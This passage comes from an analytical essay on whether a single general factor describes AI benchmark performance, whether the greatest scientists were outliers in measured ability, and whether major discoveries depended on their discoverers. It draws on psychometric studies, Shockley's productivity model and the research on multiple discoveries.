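The fit was good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation (an R² of 0.81). The capability numbers also predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. One number per model could not do this if a model's abilities were largely unrelated. Ho and colleagues still say that it is "of course not the case" that a single number cleanly captures what a model can do. They chose it for simplicity, and they found exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

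A scale of this kind orders the models but doesn't establish the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances come from the S-shaped curve the researchers assumed. IQ has the same weakness. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because psychologists defined them that way, and nobody has shown that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

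Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the general factor doesn't explain. In its dataset, the first component accounted for about half the variance. A second component, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models good at operating computers and doing office tasks from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on this second component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

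Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves results on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. When Epoch AI wrote, Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which fits the contingent world slightly better.

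In a deep world, progress on benchmarks should carry over to scientific research tasks that nobody has trained models for. In a contingent world, developers might have to train models for each part of research separately, and they would need a way to tell when a model had improved at each part.

### How much is due to size and age

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything, and larger models better than smaller ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, which ranged from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tended to score higher on it. Kearns concluded that the supposed general ability was a proxy for size. When the analysis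 allowed for size, three main factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. This version also predicted results on unseen tasks a little better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Many companies no longer publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how long it reasons. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor (an R² of 0.505) among the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

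Much of the general factor remains after these adjustments. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, the first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance. Zhu's first factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the common variance, but the margin of error ranged from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. In Kearns's data, allowing for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. With 19 equally correlated tests, the first component would still be 51% of the variance, as large as in people.

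If making a model bigger improves it at everything, then size helps explain why there is a general factor and doesn't show that the factor is an illusion. Kearns is right, though, that the factor shouldn't count as evidence of some further ability that size and training don't explain.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released since September 2024. But the last group contained only four models, and with so few, four unrelated tests would typically give a first component of about 60% by chance. When he instead added the models to a single pool one by one, the share never fell below 90%. He acknowledges the small samples, but he has little evidence for the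 "fall" in his title.

He also finds that after subtracting the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24, which he sees as a sign of hidden specialisation. But arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same figure. The factor was almost a plain average of five benchmarks, and if you subtract the average from five numbers, the remainders must add up to zero. Some of them therefore have to move in opposite directions, and the expected average correlation is −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

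Zhu's evidence for more than one dimension is better. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work, and Zhu tried to predict each of them from the other 11. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. This gain, found with linear methods, was small but statistically clear. With decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall, the simple average did better than the three factors. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark.

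A single number summarises most of the differences between AI models on current benchmarks, but leaves out a real, fairly small part of them. This is about as much support as benchmark data could give the one-dimensional view.

### Why people and models don't share a scale

Suppose two tests are closely correlated among people and equally closely correlated among AI models, but every person beats every model on one test and loses to every model on the other. Each group then has a strong general factor, but we can't say which group is more intelligent, because neither does better on both tests. Something like this happened in March 2026, when the leading models could answer science questions that most people get wrong, but failed at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The general factor in AI is the main way models differ from one another, which need not be the way people differ from one another or from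 models.

The correlations among models also have sources that hardly exist among people. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations, because newer models tend to be better in many ways at once. Cars show the same pattern. Over the last century they have become faster, safer, quieter and more comfortable, so these qualities would correlate in a table of cars from every decade, even though engineers improved the engine, the brakes and the seats separately. Adjusting for release date helps, but it can't show whether one improvement or twenty separate ones made the newer models better.

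Models are also much less independent of each other than people are. They learn from largely the same internet text, which alone may give them similar strengths and gaps. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few original models, so 4,000 of them provide far less evidence than 4,000 separate test-takers would. Developers know the popular benchmarks and train their models to do well on them, which goes further than the practice some children do for IQ tests. The people who write benchmarks choose questions that are difficult but not impossible for current models.

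A general factor can't reveal an ability that none of the tests measure, and it can easily hide one that only one test measures. Adding a thirteenth test, for problem-finding, that has no correlation with the 12 tests that correlate at 0.79 would leave the first eigenvalue at 9.69 and lower the first component's share only from 81% to 75%. The new test would produce an eigenvalue of exactly 1, well below the 1.57 that random tables reached in Zhu's analysis. Parallel analysis would therefore still find one factor, even though the AI with the highest general score might be very bad at choosing what to study.

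The same test may measure different things in people and in models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and a test can have it for one group but not another. A large vocabulary is a fair sign that a person learns quickly but a poor sign that a language model does, because the model has had the almost unlimited practice that Chollet warned about. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor but suggested calling it achievement instead of intelligence. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists give children and adults different tests, and that AI may need different tests again.

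Haznitrama and colleagues gave three tests from clinical psychology to ten AI models and to a few people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The 11 people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so forgetting accounted for most of the points they lost. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5 averaged 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the pictures came with a text description of the same information. A mediocre score would suggest poor memory in a person, but it might only mean that a model had trouble using what was in the picture.

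On a test of completing patterns, people did much better with shapes than with letters, while the models tended to do better with letters. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with roughly the same versions of the tests as people. Those two were among the strongest models in the study, so the difference between people and models may be shrinking. The sample of people was tiny, and the models date from 2025.

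Benchmark designers often don't check what their tests measure. Zhu cites a review of 445 AI benchmarks in which only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Psychologists showed that g mattered by comparing it with things outside the tests, such as job performance. The studies of AI mostly compare benchmarks with other benchmarks, and METR's time horizons are also based on a set of test tasks. A similar check for science would be to have models with different general scores do research and see whether the higher-scoring ones made more important discoveries.

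## In what sense the greatest scientists were outliers

According to premise 3, the greatest scientists were great because they stood far out on the scale that tests measure. They were outliers in impact, the difference their work made to science, because impact is how we pick them out. It is less clear whether they were outliers in measured ability, since most of them never took a test that could have measured it. Many also had an unusually large output, the amount of work they finished. Premise 3 is true only if ability explains their impact.

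### Estimating the IQs of the dead

According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman*, the psychologist Lewis Terman introduced IQ testing to America almost single-handedly. In the early 1920s he began following gifted Californian children to see how they would turn out. His colleague Catharine Cox studied people who were already famous, and estimated their IQs when young in *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses* (Cox, 1926). According to Simonton's *Galton, Terman, Cox* (2020), she included 301 leaders and creators. Among them were generals and novelists as well as scientists such as Newton and Darwin.

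Cox and her assistants read primary sources in several languages and calculated how reliable their estimates were. Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (2020) calls this work "virtually super-human". At the time, a child's IQ was their mental age divided by their real age, times 100, so a six-year-old writing letters as good as a typical nine-year-old's suggested an IQ of 150. The estimates averaged about 135 for childhood and 145 for early adulthood. Cox then adjusted them upwards to allow for thin records, giving Goethe his much-quoted 210 and Leibniz 205.

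The estimates depend heavily on which records survived. When the raters had little information, they stayed close to the average of 100. They gave Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son with very little schooling, about 105 for his childhood but about 150 for early adulthood, which was better documented. The increase is probably due more to the records than to any change in Faraday. The raters also knew whom they were rating, and a poem Goethe wrote as a child looks more remarkable to someone who knows he wrote it.

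Even taken at face value, the numbers barely support premise 3. Among Cox's subjects, estimated IQ and eminence correlated at about 0.25, or 0.16 after she allowed for the quality of the records. At 0.16, estimated IQ accounts for less than 3% of the variance in eminence. *Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain* reexamined 282 of her subjects, using unpublished data on their early health, and also found that eminence rose with estimated IQ. But all of Cox's subjects were already famous, so the correlation doesn't show how they differed from the rest of the population.

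### Roe's tests of living scientists

For *The Making of a Scientist* (1952), the psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent living researchers in physics, biology and the social sciences, most of them in their forties and fifties. *Roe's scientists* (2013), a blog post that draws on an inventory of her papers, lists the physicists Luis Alvarez and Julian Schwinger, the chemist Linus Pauling and the psychologist B. F. Skinner among them.

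An ordinary IQ test can't measure how far above the average such people are, because someone who answers every question correctly could be 2 SD above it or 5. So Roe assembled verbal, spatial and mathematical tests from difficult questions that the makers of the American college entrance exam supplied. To convert the results into IQs, she gave the same questions to a group of PhD students who had also taken standard IQ tests.

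| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical (without the physicists) | 128 | 154 | 194 |

A verbal IQ of 166 is 4.4 SD above average, so only about one person in 185,000 should reach it. The physicists are missing from the mathematical results because the few who took that test solved nearly every problem. Their verbal scores varied a good deal. The theorists averaged 64 marks and the experimenters 47, and the verbal IQs near 120 belonged to two experimental physicists.

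The Intrinsic Perspective's *Your IQ isn't 160. No one's is* challenges these figures. It quotes Roe's warning that her conversion rested on assumptions she had not checked for this data. It also cites a textbook on gifted education, according to which measurement error is commonly two to four times as large for very high scores as for scores near the average. If the usual error is about 7 points, a score of 160 could easily be off by 20. The essay is less convincing when it argues that the scientists did only moderately well because they got many questions wrong. A raw mark has to be compared with how other people did on the same questions, and the PhD students did worse. The essay also describes Roe's subjects as Nobel Prize winners, but she chose them for their reputations, and at least four won the prize only after her book came out.

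The exact figure of 166 is not very reliable, because it lies far beyond the range of the students Roe used to calibrate it. The comparison with those students is more reliable. Eminent scientists did better on hard verbal questions than students who were themselves well above average, although an extra twenty years of reading must have helped. If ability made no difference among people clever enough to get a PhD, we would not expect a gap of this size.

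### The laureates Terman missed

Terman's study is famous for leaving out two children who later won Nobel Prizes. He and his helpers screened about 168,000 candidates and ended up with 1,528 children, nearly all with IQs of 135 or more. William Shockley, who later shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, scored too low. So did Alvarez, who was about ten. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* recounts that Alvarez had a PhD from Chicago by the age of 25. None of the children Terman accepted won a Nobel Prize.

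This is weaker evidence against IQ tests than it sounds. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's procedure and found that he was unlikely to pick future laureates even if IQ scores did help to predict them. Terman accepted just under 1% of the candidates. If a future laureate had been twenty times as likely as anyone else to get in, the test would have been a very good predictor. Yet each of the two laureates he missed would still have had only an 18% chance, and he would have missed both about two times in three. Gwern, a writer on statistics and psychology, gives a similar explanation for why a New York elementary school for high-IQ children produced successful professionals but no great scientists. The school tested children very young, and children with extreme early scores tend to score closer to the average later.

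So the missing laureates show that a high IQ cut-off is a bad way to find great scientists, but not that test scores are irrelevant to great science. Warne and colleagues accept that such a cut-off works badly, and conclude that predicting eminence requires measuring several abilities as well as qualities other than ability.

Nautilus adds that the children in Terman's sample who became successful did not differ in intelligence from the others. But all the children had very high scores, and some of the differences between their scores came from measurement error, so even a real effect of intelligence would have been hard to detect.

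### Does ability stop mattering above some level?

The threshold hypothesis is that ability matters for creative achievement up to some level, often put at an IQ of about 120, and hardly at all beyond it. If so, premise 3 is false, because the difference between a competent scientist and Einstein would have almost nothing to do with ability. *The Intrinsic Perspective* defends something close to this view. It cites a study of about 50,000 people that compared the upper and lower halves of the most able 10% on 214 life outcomes, such as education and income. The two halves differed significantly on only 20 outcomes, and about 11 would be expected by chance.

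The best evidence against a threshold comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study has followed more than 5,000 talented people since 1971, most of whom took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at about the age of 12. Students normally take the SAT at 17 or 18, so it was hard enough to show differences between children who would all have got top marks on a test for their own age.

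Lubinski and Benbow, who have led the study for decades, followed up more than 2,300 participants in the top 1% of ability in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021). They divided the participants into quarters by their early scores. Over 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific publication, a patent or a very high income. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree and compared those within each group. Higher mathematics scores before 13 were associated with a better chance of a patent or a scientific paper, both among people with doctorates and among those who had stopped at a bachelor's or a master's. This suggests that the difference does not arise simply because able children get into better universities.

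Lubinski and Benbow argue that studies find a threshold when their design would hide any effect of ability above it. To detect an effect, researchers need a test that very able people can't max out, a large sample, achievements rare enough to separate these people, and decades of follow-up. The study of 214 outcomes had a large sample, but most people in either half of the top 10% have decent jobs and incomes. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, a review of the research, found almost as many thresholds as studies, as one would expect if the threshold depended on the researchers' methods.

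The threshold hypothesis therefore looks wrong, at least up to about the top 1 in 10,000, but that isn't enough to support premise 3. Lubinski and Benbow also followed 320 participants who had reached the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, about 3.7 SD above average. Of these, 44% earned doctorates, compared with under 2% of the population, and 15% held patents, compared with about 1%. But only 24% had published a peer-reviewed paper, and 7.5% had tenure at a research university. A similar group from another talent search included a holder of 43 patents and a professional poker player. Presumably many of these people could have been scientists but preferred to do something else.

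In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 such children with 586 graduate students from leading American science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful. That is impressive for a test taken before the age of 13, but earning a place in one of those departments, which took years of work in the subject, predicted success just as well.

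The pattern of abilities mattered too. Among 563 participants who also took tests of spatial ability, those who later published in science, technology or mathematics tended to be strong in mathematical, verbal and spatial reasoning, while inventors were stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning. Together, the three scores explained 18% of the differences between four kinds of creative work. The study shows that ability helps people reach achievements that perhaps one person in a hundred reaches, such as publishing a peer-reviewed paper, but it has far too few participants to show what separates Einstein from a good professor.

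### Great scientists at school

None of this fits Wolf's suggestion that being good at school gets in the way of genius. His anecdotes are also weaker than they look. The Intrinsic Perspective reports that Einstein did fine in the mathematics part of the Zurich entrance exam but failed the language, botany and zoology parts. A year later he left his Swiss school with top marks in algebra, geometry and physics. At university his marks were good but not outstanding, and he skipped many lectures. The Intrinsic Perspective estimates from his grades that his IQ was around 120 or 130. This estimate is guesswork, because a student who stays at home to read physics can lose marks for reasons unrelated to ability.

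Edison's teacher dismissed him after knowing him for a few months, and his mother then taught him at home. Barbara McClintock received her doctorate at 25, and her critics were fellow geneticists, not her teachers. They doubted the work she presented in the early 1950s, when she was already a member of the National Academy of Sciences.

The physicist Richard Feynman, whose school IQ was only about 125, would have been a better example for Wolf. But even in his case, the most likely explanation is that the test was too easy to measure unusual mathematical talent. Feynman finished among the top five in the Putnam competition, the leading mathematics contest for American undergraduates.

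### Why output is so uneven

People differ much more in their output than in their IQ scores. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now known as Lotka's law. For every 100 people with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Under this law, about 61% of authors write a single paper and about 6% write ten or more. If nobody writes more than 1,000, that 6% write about 62% of all papers. IQ scores are never distributed like this, partly because psychologists have designed them to follow a bell curve.

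Shockley tried to explain the difference in 1957. The Incidental Economist, a research blog, credits him as one of the first to notice how uneven scientific productivity is. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* admires his paper but sees in it the roots of the eugenics he later promoted. The model itself doesn't depend on those views. Shockley supposed that publishing a paper requires eight things: choosing a good problem, working on it well, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, being determined enough to submit the paper, and persisting through the revisions. A scientist's output P is the product of these factors, not their sum:

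P = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅ × F₆ × F₇ × F₈

If the average scientist scores 1 on each of the eight factors, someone who is 50% above average on all of them has an output of 1.5⁸, or about 26 times the average. If the factors were averaged instead, that person would be only 50% more productive than average. Because the factors multiply, someone who is ten times better than average at working on problems but a tenth as good at choosing them has only average output.

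Suppose the eight abilities are independent, their logarithms follow bell curves, and being 50% above average in an ability means being 1 SD above the middle of its curve. The logarithm of output then follows a bell curve too, and an output of 26 times the average is 2.8 SD above the middle, which about one scientist in 430 would reach. A scientist could reach it with no ability rarer than one in six, so an extreme outlier in output doesn't have to be an extreme outlier in any single ability.

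In this model every factor matters equally, but each accounts for only an eighth of the variation in the logarithm of output, so its correlation with that logarithm is about 0.35. In a multiplicative process, even an important ability will look like a poor predictor when researchers study it alone. This may help explain why Schwartz, in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, concluded that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time were each of little use for understanding productivity across several fields.

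Shockley never measured his eight factors separately, so his model is an untested explanation of the pattern, and other processes could produce a similar curve. Still, his first factor is finding a problem, which Wolf thinks exams leave out. A test of answering questions would cover the second factor better than most of the others.

### Luck, reputation and impact

Most finished work has little impact. One industrial research group of about 75 people had some 10,000 casual ideas over a decade. These led to about 1,000 written proposals and 100 patent applications. About ten of the inventions were commercially significant, and one changed an industry. Great scientists could have had better ideas, more ideas, or just better luck.

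Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), using the careers of thousands of scientists. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication. A scientist's most cited paper, they found, was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. Scientists do tend to have their biggest success fairly early, but mainly because that is when they publish most. The model that fitted best was:

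c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper gets, p is the paper's luck, drawn from the same distribution for every scientist, and Q is specific to the scientist. For an equally lucky paper, someone with a Q of 2 gets twice as many citations as someone with a Q of 1. Q hardly changed over a career, and it identified Nobel laureates better than a count of papers did.

Amodei took it as a sign of skill that the same few people make discovery after discovery. The stability of Q partly supports this, because the same person wouldn't stay lucky for thirty years. But nobody knows what Q consists of. It could include ability, taste in problems, a well-equipped laboratory or a famous name. A famous name could raise Q because citations measure attention, and well-known people get more of it.

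The sociologist Robert Merton called this last possibility the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more. It is also known as cumulative advantage. A small early success brings a better job, which brings better students and more money, which bring further success. In 2018, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found a clear example in Dutch research funding. They compared young scientists who had just won an early grant with others who had just missed it, though reviewers had given both groups almost the same scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding. The two groups had started out practically equal, so the later gap can't have come from ability.

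Cumulative advantage can produce a huge difference in impact from a small difference in ability, or even from none. It also leaves out able people who never got a first chance. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould was nearly certain that people as talented as Einstein had lived and died in cotton fields and sweatshops.

### Why extremes rarely coincide

Even if ability did help to cause achievement, we shouldn't expect the highest achiever to have the highest ability. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. In a population of a million, the most intelligent person is about 4.9 SD above average in intelligence but probably about average in conscientiousness, so their combined score is about 4.9. About 1,350 people are more than 3 SD above average in intelligence,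 and the most conscientious of them is about 3.3 SD above average in conscientiousness. That person's combined score is at least 6.3, so they end up richer than the most intelligent person.

The general rule is easy to state when both traits follow bell curves. If their correlation is r, people who are x SD out on one are on average r × x SD out on the other. Here is what this means for somebody 4 SD out in achievement:

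| Correlation | Expected ability | As an IQ | Chance of being 4 SD out in ability too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 SD | 112 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 2 SD | 130 | 1 in 96 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 SD | 148 | 1 in 11 |

The true correlation between ability and scientific achievement is unknown, and it must depend on the field. If it were 0.5, which is generous for a single test, a one-in-32,000 achiever would typically be in the top 2% for ability. Roe's physicists may have had even higher ability than that, but they had also been through the selection involved in a demanding mathematical subject.

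Selection can also hide the value of ability. In the forum discussion of *Why the tails come apart*, one reader pointed out that mathematical and verbal scores are negatively correlated at any one university, although they are positively correlated in the population. A university admits students with similar totals, so those who are weaker in one subject have to be stronger in the other. Successful scientists are also a selected group, and those with less raw ability must have had something else, such as stamina or good taste in problems. The psychologist Anders Ericsson claimed that IQ and productivity are unrelated among working scientists. Even if he was right, ability could still have been important in getting them there.

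Sometimes extremes do coincide. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* gives the example of Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was the most famous bodybuilder of his time, a leading film star and a state governor, and who had made a fortune in property before his film career. These achievements weren't independent, because fame in one field helped him enter the next. The table assumes no such effect at the top. Cumulative advantage in science may violate that assumption, but it links one achievement to another much more than it links achievement to ability.

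### An AI that is extreme only on tests

The table's rule can't be validly applied to an AI. If a model scored 6 SD above the average person on a test and the correlation were 0.5, the rule would give an expected achievement 3 SD above average, which is excellent but below Einstein's level. But the rule describes people drawn from one population, and it works because someone with an extreme test score is usually about average in everything else. An AI may be far worse than any working scientist at some of the other things a discovery needs, and far better than all of them at others.

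Shockley's model is a better guide. Current AI models write quickly, keep working after criticism and will revise a paper as often as anyone asks, so they could score very high on several of his eight factors. They are less certain to do well at choosing a problem or recognising a worthwhile result. METR's staff rated even the newest models as only borderline at designing new evaluations, which requires both. If the factors multiply, an AI with one factor close to zero would still produce little, even if its test scores improved.

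But human careers are a poor guide to what an AI can achieve, because developers can make thousands of copies of it, run them for months and keep only the best results. Sinatra and colleagues' formula shows how much this might help. Suppose the logarithm of luck follows a bell curve with an SD of 1. The best of 100 attempts will then typically have about 12 times the impact of an ordinary attempt, and the best of 10,000 about 47 times. If a great scientist makes 100 attempts, an AI with a quarter of that scientist's Q could therefore nearly match the best of them by making 10,000. The AI would be an outlier in impact because of how much it produced, even though its average idea would not be exceptional.

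Copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so 10,000 copies are worth fewer than 10,000 independent attempts. If the copies shared half the variation in luck, the best of 10,000 attempts would be only about 15 times as good as an ordinary one.

The other limit is that someone has to find the best attempt among the 10,000. In mathematics this takes little effort, because a computer can check a formal proof. In physics it can be very slow. Astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test the bending of light that Einstein had predicted in 1915, and they had only one theory to check. With thousands of rival theories, choosing which ones to test with an expedition would itself take the judgement that Shockley listed as his third factor.

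### Is the solitary genius obsolete?

If none of today's best scientists could be another Einstein, an AI might not need to be one to replace them. In *Is Scientific Genius Obsolete?*, Simonton, a psychologist who has studied scientific genius for more than three decades, suspects that it no longer exists. He reserves the word "genius" for people whose ideas are original, useful and surprising, in the sense that they go beyond the existing expertise of a field. Such people used to either found a new science, as Galileo did with telescopic astronomy, or overturn the basic concepts of an old one, as Darwin did.

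Simonton thinks the opportunities to found a new science and to transform an existing one may both be gone. Every possible science might already exist, and the principles of the natural sciences are now too well established to change much. Research has also become so specialised that the best of it comes from large teams and is work that no member could have done alone. He thinks science will continue, and compares it to athletics, in which champions still win gold medals but beat the old record by a fraction of a second. He suspects that becoming a first-rate scientist now takes more intelligence than becoming a genius did in the seventeenth century.

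This last point makes premise 3 harder to defend. If Simonton is right, today's leading physicists may well be more extreme outliers in ability than some of the founders of their subject, yet none of them will have a comparable impact.

His main example of a failed revolution is *A New Kind of Science* (2002), in which Stephen Wolfram, the designer of the Mathematica software, tried to rebuild science on very simple computer programs. One failure proves little, because most attempted revolutions in the past failed too. Success can also take a long time to show. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. After a decade or two, his attempt would also have looked like a failure.

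Physicists have also been wrong about this before. In 1894 Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that most of the great underlying principles of physics seemed firmly established. Quantum theory followed within six years and special relativity within eleven. Physics today has an obvious gap in its foundations, since nobody has combined general relativity with quantum theory. Simonton concedes that he would be wrong if someone produced a "theory of everything" that united the four fundamental forces, made surprising, testable predictions, needed few assumptions and forced introductory textbooks to be rewritten.

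The claim about teams is also open to doubt. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). Judging by later citations, small teams were more likely to introduce new ideas, while large teams mostly developed existing ones. Few of today's important discoveries have a single author, but a team of three is still much closer in size to a lone scientist, such as Einstein in the patent office, than to a particle physics collaboration of thousands.

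Simonton's reasons don't all apply equally to AI. A model that has read the entire literature may be able to revive solitary genius if it has died out because no person can learn enough of a modern science. But if the reason is that the basic principles are already correct, no intelligence, human or artificial, will overturn them.

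## Whether great discoveries needed their discoverers

A scientist can have exceptional impact and still have been replaceable. Darwin transformed biology, but in 1858, before he had published his theory of natural selection, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay that set out much the same idea. If Darwin had died young, biologists could have learned about natural selection from Wallace at almost the same time. A discoverer's counterfactual impact, the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them, can be much smaller than their fame suggests. If many competent scientists could have made the greatest discoveries, an AI might make discoveries as great without being exceptional at anything.

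People who call a scientist replaceable may mean that somebody else would have made the discovery within a few years, or only that somebody would have made it eventually, perhaps a century later. They may also mean that the discovery would have taken the same form, but neither of the first two claims implies this. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus but used different notation, and the British mathematicians who kept Newton's notation fell behind the rest of Europe for about a century.

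Even a short delay in making a discovery can be costly. If a discovery is worth $1 billion a year and someone else would have made it three years later, its discoverer added about $3 billion, and more if other discoveries had to wait for it.

### Discoveries made more than once

The argument that discoverers are replaceable rests on multiple discoveries, which two or more people make independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of these and concluded that once the preconditions are in place, an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone with the US patent office on the same day. At least four people have a claim to the steamboat, and Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, quotes the anthropologist Leslie White, who thought that an ape could have put a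 boat and an engine together.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who named the Matthew effect, made the best-known version of the argument. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He thought that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one researcher, are the normal case, and that singletons, made by only one, need explaining. Many singletons may have been on their way to becoming multiples when the other researchers read the published result and gave up. Priority disputes support his view. Scientists as eminent as Newton fought bitterly over who was first, and many hurried into print because they expected a rival to make the same discovery.

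Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance are a favourite example in this debate. Mendel published them 34 years before three botanists rediscovered them within a few months in 1900. He was decades ahead of his time, but he made little difference to biology because other biologists ignored his paper. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber concluded from the rediscoveries that nobody could have discovered the laws at any other time, but Mendel's paper is evidence against this.

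The psychologist Herbert Simon tried to show that even a Nobel Prize-winning discovery was easy. As Simonton recounts, Simon told eight applied mathematicians over lunch that he had data that followed a straight line at one end and an exponential curve at the other, and asked for a smooth formula to fit both. Within minutes, five of them found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of hot objects. But Simon had already chosen the problem and described the data in the most helpful way, and his colleagues might have seen the formula as students. They also didn't find the physics behind it, which Planck did by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. That assumption was the beginning of quantum theory.

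A list of multiples proves that independent discovery happens, but not that it is common. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy collected studies that tried to measure how often it happens. Structural biologists submit their protein models to a central database before publication, so their records are unusually complete. More than one team had independently done the same work for only 2.9% of proteins. If an abandoned idea has a 3% chance each year of being published by somebody else, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Important problems attract more people, so their yearly chance may be higher. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in 20 years falls to 12%.

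Clancy therefore expects there to be many backup discoverers for ideas that look important in advance, but few for those whose importance only becomes clear later. CRISPR may have been one of the latter. Few researchers studied it for years, and then several groups turned it into a gene-editing tool within about a year of each other. This favours Wolf's explanation of the delay, that too few people were asking what CRISPR might be for. However, biologists did not work out some of the necessary mechanism until around 2010, so part of the delay may have had nothing to do with intelligence or curiosity.

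### Discovery as a matter of chance

Simonton thinks that chance explains the pattern of multiples better than either genius or the spirit of the times. He tested a model suggested by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some men grab the same apple, and some apples stay on the tree. If μ is the average number of successes per discovery, the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery follows the Poisson distribution:

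P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

| Average successes (μ) | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

If possible discoveries average one discoverer each, pairs of discoverers should outnumber trios by three to one, and trios should outnumber quartets by four to one. According to Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a Poisson model accounted for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. In a second study, of 579 multiples, the chance theory again did best, and the spirit of the times came second. Simonton inferred that scientists miss a large share of possible discoveries, so scientific progress is far from inevitable. This is an extrapolation, since nobody can list the discoveries that have not been made.

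The model also leaves out differences in difficulty. Suppose half of all discoveries have an average of 0.1 and the other half an average of 1.9. The overall average would still be one, but scientists would miss 53% of discoveries instead of 37%. About 99% of the multiples would come from the easy half, so we could learn almost nothing about the hard half from a list of multiples. A discovery with an average of 0.01 would need a hundred times as much effort to reach an average of one, and scientists would still miss it 37% of the time.

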